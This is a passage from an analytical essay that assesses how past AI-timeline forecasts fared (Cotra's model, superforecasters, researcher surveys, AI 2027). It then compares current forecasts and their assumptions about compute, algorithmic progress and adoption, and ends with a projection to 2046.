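| Cotra's inputs for after 2025 | 2.3× | 33 | 2053 |
| Alexander's figure for her forecast | 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
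| The same, with methods improving threefold | 8.3× | 13 | 2033 |
| Later estimate of actual growth | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

The 3.6-fold figure is doubtful, because Alexander also gives it as the actual growth in physical compute, and it leads to 2042 rather than the 2050s. If it is right, correcting algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the ten years of error. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025, which have physical compute growing only 1.7-fold a year, fit her published date better. With those inputs, physical compute matters almost as much as algorithmic progress. It is too early to call her compute forecast wrong, because growth in spending has to slow at some point.

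The model also left out the length of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that developers have lengthened frontier runs 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. This omission will matter less over a longer period, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense and developers will reach that limit around 2027 at the current rate.

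### How John Crox moved the date to 2030

Alexander takes his growth figures from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's version of the model. That version includes the help that AI gives to AI research, and it originally predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Alexander writes that the model predicts AGI in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but this account leaves out an important step.

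Crox's new growth rates moved the date only to late 2034. He then also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research work. In Davidson's model, this implies that full automation needs 5,000 times less compute than Davidson had assumed. Together, the two changes moved the date to late 2028. Crox's date of 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, in which full automation arrives in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. He admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with data, so the 2030 date depends on a guess as well as on measured growth.

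The threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency is also uncertain, and so is any judgment of the forecasts based on it. If Whitfill's rough correction for selection bias were right, even Cotra's figure of 1.3-fold would have been too high, though few researchers think methods have improved that slowly.

No one has shown that Cotra's median forecast of 2050 is wrong. Alexander calls it implausible because most people who discuss the question now give earlier dates, but this compares it with other forecasts rather than with events. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and said this was mostly because of further thought and discussion rather than news. Some readers suspect that forecasters adjust uncertain inputs until the answer looks respectable. Alexander doubts that Cotra did this, because she had only one good study of algorithmic progress in machine learning to use.

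Some critics identified the weak points early. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, such as one about algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it treated growth rates as fixed numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did. He thought researchers would find a new approach if the existing one was going to take until the 2050s. So far he looks right about the pace, but most of the progress has come from the existing approach.

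### The superforecasters of 2022

Two years after Cotra's report, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people, including 80 superforecasters, estimated the risk of various catastrophes. Some of the questions matched inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' answers with Cotra's. The growth rates in the table's last column are Epoch AI's estimates as Crox used them.

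| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | about $400 million |
| Later growth in that cost, per year | 1.3× | 1.1× | about 2.5× |
| Growth in computation per dollar, per year | 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.35–1.6× |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, per year | 1.2–1.4× | 1.5× | about 3× |

The first row is the clearest test. The $400 million is an estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Cotra's forecast was therefore about 2.5 times too high. The superforecasters had two more years of information, but their forecast was 11 times too low, and it was already too low in 2023. Many of them had estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier, instead of asking how much companies would pay for a much better model.

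The other rows are less conclusive, because the forecasts run to 2050 or 2100 and growth may slow. The questions also differed. For instance, the superforecasters predicted retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts large companies get. The superforecasters came closer than Cotra on algorithmic efficiency, but their question was only about image classification.

Putting the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model moves its median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar finds that their forecast of slow growth in spending makes the largest difference. With their answers, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance, with transformative AI defined as growth of more than 15% in world output in a single year.

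Superforecasters also gave a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, and the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070. They earn their reputation mostly by forecasting events a year or two ahead, and that experience may not help much in forecasting something that multiplies every year.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked machine-learning researchers when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey.

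The 13-year drop came between two surveys taken about a year apart. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. A forecaster who has taken all the evidence into account should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, yet all three revisions moved the date for HLMI earlier. Researchers had probably underestimated what scaling could do, even though GPT-3's results had been public since 2020.

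Small changes in wording also affect forecasts greatly. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The median answer for occupations was 2116, almost seventy years later than the median for tasks. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two answers should be close together.

Nobody can check these dates yet, but the 2016 survey also included narrower questions. The researchers expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do so about three years early. They thought AI would need until about 2050 to match the best students in the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's exam, on which the best student scored 90. But they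 were too optimistic in expecting robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022.

These errors suggest that the researchers misjudged which kinds of work AI would be able to do first. Essays and mathematics have huge amounts of text to train on or answers that a program can check, while laundry has neither.

### Forecasts for 2025

More recent forecasts cover shorter periods, so their results are already in. Around the end of 2024, the organisation AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress in 2025. Most had a few years of experience in AI at most, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

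| Test | Starting score | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

These are good forecasts, especially for a group so enthusiastic about AI. The largest error was an underestimate of scores on Cybench, a hacking test. Some respondents had thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on it for fear of unwelcome attention.

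SWE-bench Verified was the only test on which the forecasters predicted too high a score, and flaws in the test may be part of the reason. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, out of the test's 500. At least 59% of the 138, or about 16% of the whole test, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. This could explain why scores rose so slowly after they passed 70%. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty questions held scores down, since separate analyses put the error rate at 5–10%.

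The forecasters did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. If the respondents had applied the same growth to a more accurate $6.4 billion, they would have forecast about $22 billion. The rest came from revenue growing faster than even these enthusiasts expected.

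Forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. This is a reason to doubt that voters will force a slowdown, although concern may have grown since then.

Individual predictions seem to have been less accurate than AI Digest's survey. *2025 in AI predictions* (2025) checks a collection of forecasts about 2025 and finds that most overestimated what AI would be able to do. The collection isn't a fair sample, because people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to publish predictions about the near future. Asking everyone the same question, as a survey does, avoids part of this problem, but AI Digest's respondents also chose to take part.

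### How accurate has "AI 2027" been?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over programming and then AI research within about two years. Its main driver is the automation of AI R&D rather than money or chips. The group has stressed that the scenario was faster than its members' median forecasts, so slower progress would not be surprising.

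AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports mixed results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The forecast of the time horizon for programming tasks was much more accurate. The actual trend stayed close to the central path of the group's model, though it was slower than a curve the group had drawn by mistake. The group later estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At 80%, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would happen after two and a half years.

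AI Futures Project was less accurate about the driver, and concedes that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. A few months after the scenario appeared, METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had saved them time. By the end of the year, the group thought the speed-up had roughly reached the level it had assumed for early 2025.

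Capabilities advanced almost as fast in 2025 as the scenario predicted, although AI contributed less to research than expected. Spending and human research must have supplied more of the progress than the scenario assumed. That doesn't refute its forecast for 2027, since AI has contributed much more to research in 2026.

### From one year to twenty

A good forecasting record over one year is weak evidence of who will be right over twenty. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast the 2025 benchmarks about equally well. The two groups can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, puts much less trust in benchmarks as a measure of progress towards it than do forecasters such as Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

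Short tests also hide errors that grow over time. Suppose a forecaster expects algorithmic efficiency to grow 1.3-fold a year when it really grows threefold. After one year the forecast is wrong by a factor of 2.3, which is hard to notice because efficiency is hard to measure accurately. After twenty years it is wrong by a factor of almost 20 million, or about seven years of growth in effective compute at the recent pace. If the errors were random from year to year, they would partly cancel out, and the typical total would be only about 40-fold. The mistakes in past forecasts look more like persistent misjudgements of a growth rate than random errors.

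The few long-range forecasts that have come due are a poor basis for correcting forecasts in general. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one widely used collection came from just three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Forecasters who share ideas tend to make the same mistakes, so the collection contains far fewer independent tests than forecasts. The popular rule that AI forecasts are always too optimistic fits the first AI scientists well, but it would have misled anyone who applied it to the superforecasters' figure for training costs or to the revenue forecasts for 2025.

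Forecasters have done best with the price of computation, which has fallen fairly steadily for sixty years. They have done worse with methods, which the field's founders thought easy to find and Cotra expected to improve slowly. Recently they have also underestimated how much companies would spend and how much customers would pay. Even the hardware trend is a less reliable guide to the next twenty years than it was for Moravec, because transistors can't shrink much further.

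The HLMI surveys give a rough idea of how much uncertainty is reasonable. If the median forecast of thousands of researchers can shift by 13 years within about a year, a forecast for the 2040s that came within ten years of the truth would be a good one.

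## What do current forecasts for the next twenty years assume?

The median dates for advanced AI in the best-known current forecasts range from 2028 to 2050. Some of that spread comes from different definitions of advanced AI, because an AI that can replace programmers should arrive well before one that outperforms professionals in every desk job. The rest comes from disagreement about what will drive progress and for how long.

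### What does each date refer to?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives the earliest date. It forecasts when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group made its dates slightly earlier. The dates now also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, an assumption on which the group's members had differed. A cap on research compute like the one Larsen and Dean propose could therefore delay the Automated Coder without making the forecast wrong.

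Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict when AI will reach two milestones. For "weakly general AI", a single system has to pass a written Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game from less than 100 hours of play. The "first general AI system" has to pass a longer Turing test that includes pictures and sound, and direct a robot to assemble a model car. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the first milestone, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the second, from about 1,900.

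The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. Under its demanding definition, AGI must beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If it arrives by then, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

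People often quote the panel's median date of 2050 without its condition, which is that AGI arrives this century. The panel's median probability for that is 80%, and half of it falls before 2050, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. This estimate is rough because the median date and the median probability may come from different people, but the panel's unconditional median date must be some years after 2050.

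| Forecast | What has to arrive | Median date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | Automated Coder | mid-2028 or slightly earlier | fastest feasible progress |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | none |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system", with a robot | October 2032 | none |
| AI Impacts survey | HLMI, including physical work | 2042 | no major disruption to science |
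| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AGI, non-physical occupations only | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

Differences in definition can't explain the whole range of forecasts. HLMI has to do physical work too, so it should arrive after the panel's AGI, yet researchers in the AI Impacts survey expect it eight years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Respondents to these surveys don't have to give a model behind their forecasts, so it is hard to tell which driver a median of 2050 depends on.

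### Forecasting from the help AI gives programmers

The AI Futures Project does publish its model. The original version relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. The August version adds two other methods and gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In the simplest form of this method, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

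**months to wait = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))**

Kokotajlo thinks that the uplift is now 2-fold, that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold uplift, and that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. On these estimates, the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028.

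A much smaller uplift today wouldn't completely change the forecast. If it is only 1.04-fold, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, the wait is 44 months, until spring 2030. Raising the doubling time to ten months has almost the same effect.

The evidence for the doubling time is thin. In Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, uplift rose from 1.25-fold to 4-fold in seven months, which implies a doubling time of two months. But the two figures aren't really comparable, because the first is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Programmers also misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR's 2025 experiment showed. The group lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the newer model, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months partly reflects colleagues'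 opinions.

The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group's median estimates of current revenue growth are between fivefold and sevenfold a year. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 4.7-fold a year, which is already slightly below that range.

All three methods give similar dates. Kokotajlo sees this as some reason for more confidence, but it is a fairly weak one because the methods share one projection of effective compute and the same few people chose the inputs. Those people admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

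Some of the forecasters expect slower progress than the model predicts. Eli Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and for the model's assumption that data improves in step with algorithms. His colleague Brendan Halstead's version of the model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he lowers these to 60% and 80%. The AI Futures Project also expects compute and human labour to grow more slowly in later years, so if the Automated Coder doesn't arrive soon, it could take much longer.

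The group's model relies on feedback from automated research to reach its next milestone, an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the August version, a better method helps only after developers have trained a model with it, which makes this stage slower than before. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives another reason for caution. A company can double its output by doubling everything in its factory, but doubling the number of research teams may not double the number of discoveries, because two teams can make the same one.

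### Ord's case for a slowdown after 2027

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, expects extra compute to produce less progress than it used to. The first reasoning models gained a lot from little extra compute because developers had hardly used reinforcement learning on language models before. If pre-training takes 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning takes 0.1, then a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.1 units to 2, which is less than double. The next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much.

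Developers can also let models reason for longer, but they pay for the extra compute with every answer. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Ord estimates that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times as much compute for answering. In February he expected slight slowing during 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+" (*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026)). He suggested that scaling might be about half as important in future as it had been.

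The cheap period does seem to be ending, since Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training have begun to match and overtake pre-training in compute use. But METR found that Anthropic's models improved almost twice as fast over that year as before. Ord had partly allowed for this, since he thought developers could afford about two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning and expected a lot of new computing capacity to arrive. Progress in 2027 and 2028 will be a fairer test of his argument.

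Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any level of capability falls fast, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Genewein and colleagues cite two studies in which the price of a fixed benchmark score fell each year, by 5- to 10-fold in one and 13-fold in the other. At those rates, a hundredfold increase in the cost of an answer would be reversed in about two to three years. Ord's cost problem therefore looks temporary for any particular ability, but it would recur at the frontier, where each new ability starts out expensive.

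Ord also warns that reinforcement learning works mainly on tasks with checkable answers, so benchmarks may overstate progress on everything else. In a July interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he said that transformative AI was likely a decade away and that AI self-improvement might not work. He doesn't put much weight on any single date, and he argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will begin to transform the world.

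### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, over decades, but they don't expect its capabilities to stall. On their site, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that change will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because benefits and risks arise when people use AI, and many of the obstacles to using it lie outside the technology.

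Narayanan divides AI development and adoption into four stages in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with them, and finally whole organisations change. The last stage is the slowest. When factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric machines, they gained little until they redesigned their factories around electricity, which took about 40 years. A similar delay after ChatGPT's release in 2022 would last until 2062.

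This view conflicts with the AI Futures Project's on software engineering. Narayanan thinks writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, and testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, a project would still take two thirds as long, so engineers would work only 1.5 times as fast, and no company would fire them because of that. An Automated Coder has to take over much of the remaining two thirds as well.

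Narayanan's team also measured whether AI agents give the same result every time, cope with small changes in their task and recognise their own failures. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This helps explain why companies use agents more to assist staff than to replace them. The gap may not last for decades, since developers had little reason to work on reliability while their models couldn't do the tasks at all.

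Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. He doubts that such self-improvement would transform the economy quickly, because a new medicine, for instance, would still need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits.

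The speed of adoption also affects the pace of research, because customers' money pays for the data centres. Spending can't keep growing at 77% a year until 2030 unless AI brings in about $6 trillion a year by then, which seems impossible if most organisations need decades to adapt. But Anthropic took in 13 times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as a year earlier, before most of its customers had reorganised anything, so early adopters alone can evidently pay for several more years of growth.

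### What could slow the tenfold trend?

*From AGI to ASI*, which Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind first published in June 2026, extends the trend of the past decade, with hardware improving 1.5-fold a year, investment growing 2.5-fold and algorithms improving 3-fold. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which the researchers round down to 10. Ten years at that rounded rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

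They list seven frictions that could slow progress, but they don't lower the tenfold estimate to account for them, because they can't tell which will matter. Some would reduce one of the three factors. Investment can't keep growing 2.5-fold if chips, energy or revenue fall short. Better chips help less if they are often waiting for data from memory or other chips. Algorithms may improve more slowly as good data runs out and discoveries get harder to make.

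Genewein and colleagues think automation could largely overcome the last of these. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could increase its research effort 18-fold in about 15 months, an increase that took the chip industry four decades. However, they accept that the need to run experiments could limit the company's AI researchers.

Other frictions would leave effective compute growing but make it less useful. Neural networks trained as they are today may not be enough for AGI, however large they get. Developers also need a quick way to tell whether a change has made a model more intelligent in general, and nobody knows how to do this once the model is better than its human judges (the "evaluation problem"). Without a good test of general intelligence, AI systems that improve themselves might get better only at whatever their tests measure. METR's difficulties with long, open-ended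 tasks suggest that this problem has already begun.

The "abstraction barrier" is more speculative. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author, argues that AI learns its concepts from human writing and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at quantum mechanics. That may be right, but no human of the time could have done so either without two centuries of experiments. The example therefore doesn't show whether the model would fail because AI can't form fundamentally new concepts or because it lacked the observations.

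The remaining friction is that people could deliberately slow AI progress, for example after an accident or a public backlash. Genewein and colleagues expect commercial and international competition to create pressure against slowing down.

### A projection to 2046

The *International AI Safety Report* 2026 covers future progress only to 2030, and describes slower, steady and much faster progress as all plausible over that period. Any projection to 2046 has to make assumptions about the sixteen years after that.

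Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year from 2026 to 2030, which adds four powers of ten. Companies then reach the limit of what they can spend, and their budgets grow by only 3% a year, roughly in line with the world economy. Computation per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, less than the past 1.5-fold, because transistors can hardly shrink any further. These are all assumptions, chosen to show how much each driver matters. The gain from 2030 to 2046 is then:

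**powers of ten gained = 16 × log₁₀(1.03 × 1.3 × yearly improvement in methods)**

If methods still improve threefold a year, effective compute grows about fourfold a year and gains another 9.7 orders of magnitude in total. If methods improve only 1.3-fold a year, effective compute grows 1.7-fold a year and gains 3.9 orders of magnitude.

The lower figure for methods is close to the rate expected if better methods come only from more experiments. In the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, methods eventually improve 0.95 times as fast as experimental compute on a logarithmic scale. Under the assumptions above, compute grows 1.34-fold a year after 2030, so methods would improve about 1.32-fold a year. The fall from threefold would take a few years. The parameter β sets how quickly discoveries get harder. If β is 1, methods improve 2.3-fold in the first year and 1.4-fold in the fifth.

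The last column of the table converts these gains into points on Epoch AI's index, assuming each point continues to take 15% more effective compute. The index has recently risen 14 points a year.

| Methods after 2030 | Powers of ten gained, 2030–2046 | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Improve 3-fold a year | 9.7 | 10 |
| Slow down as compute does | 4.5 | 5 |
| Improve 1.3-fold a year | 3.9 | 4 |

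In the two slower cases, about half of the progress between 2026 and 2046 happens in the first four years. An ability that narrowly misses 2030 could then take many more years to arrive, which is a good reason for a forecast to combine an early median with a substantial chance of a very late date.

Spending has a small direct effect after 2030. Budget growth of 10% a year instead of 3% would add half a power of ten by 2046, or about one power of ten if it also made methods improve faster. Methods account for the entire difference between the first and last rows, which is almost six powers of ten.

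For methods to keep improving threefold a year while compute grows so slowly, research effort in the same model would have to grow 3.2-fold a year, or about 100-million-fold by 2046. Growth in compute would supply only a factor of 100, so AI systems doing research would have to make each unit of compute a million times more productive. This is more plausible than it sounds, because methods would by then be 43 million times as efficient and the same chips could run vastly more of these systems. But if their research needed ever larger experiments, the outcome would be closer to the slower cases.

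The assumed growth in effective compute before 2030 is probably too high. If the four largest spenders increased their capital expenditure 2.5-fold a year, it would rise from $725 billion in 2026 to $28 trillion in 2030, almost a fifth of world output. If it kept growing by 77% a year instead, effective compute would grow eightfold a year and gain 3.6 powers of ten by 2030 rather than four, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about methods.

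### Which disagreements will be settled by 2030?

Kokotajlo's forecast is the easiest to check early. His inputs imply that by August 2027, engineers at the leading companies will work about six times as fast with AI as without it. An experiment that randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI could measure this much better than staff surveys do. If the speedup is only threefold by then, his doubling time is too short. Outsiders would need the companies' help to run this experiment.

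Ord's slowdown should also be visible by 2030, if researchers can still build tests hard enough to measure it. Company accounts will show whether revenue has grown fast enough to justify the spending. If growth in compute slows before 2030, it will become clear in the following years whether progress in methods slows too. The projection to 2046 depends most on what it assumes about this. If growth in compute doesn't slow, the question will stay open. If an Automated Coder arrives in 2028, people will soon learn whether it leads quickly to AI that matches top experts in other fields.

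Four years is too short a time to settle whether organisations need decades to adapt, or to refute a median date of 2050. But if an AI beat most professionals in nearly every desk job by 2030, that date would look very doubtful.

New evidence won't settle other disagreements, because they are about what counts as AGI. Narayanan already accepts that AGI is here in one sense, since today's models could transform the economy once institutions adapt to them. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, by contrast, requires AI that can do the work of every non-physical occupation. Metaculus's definition requires a robot that can assemble a model car, so it could remain unmet even after an Automated Coder exists and the Institute's definition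 is satisfied.
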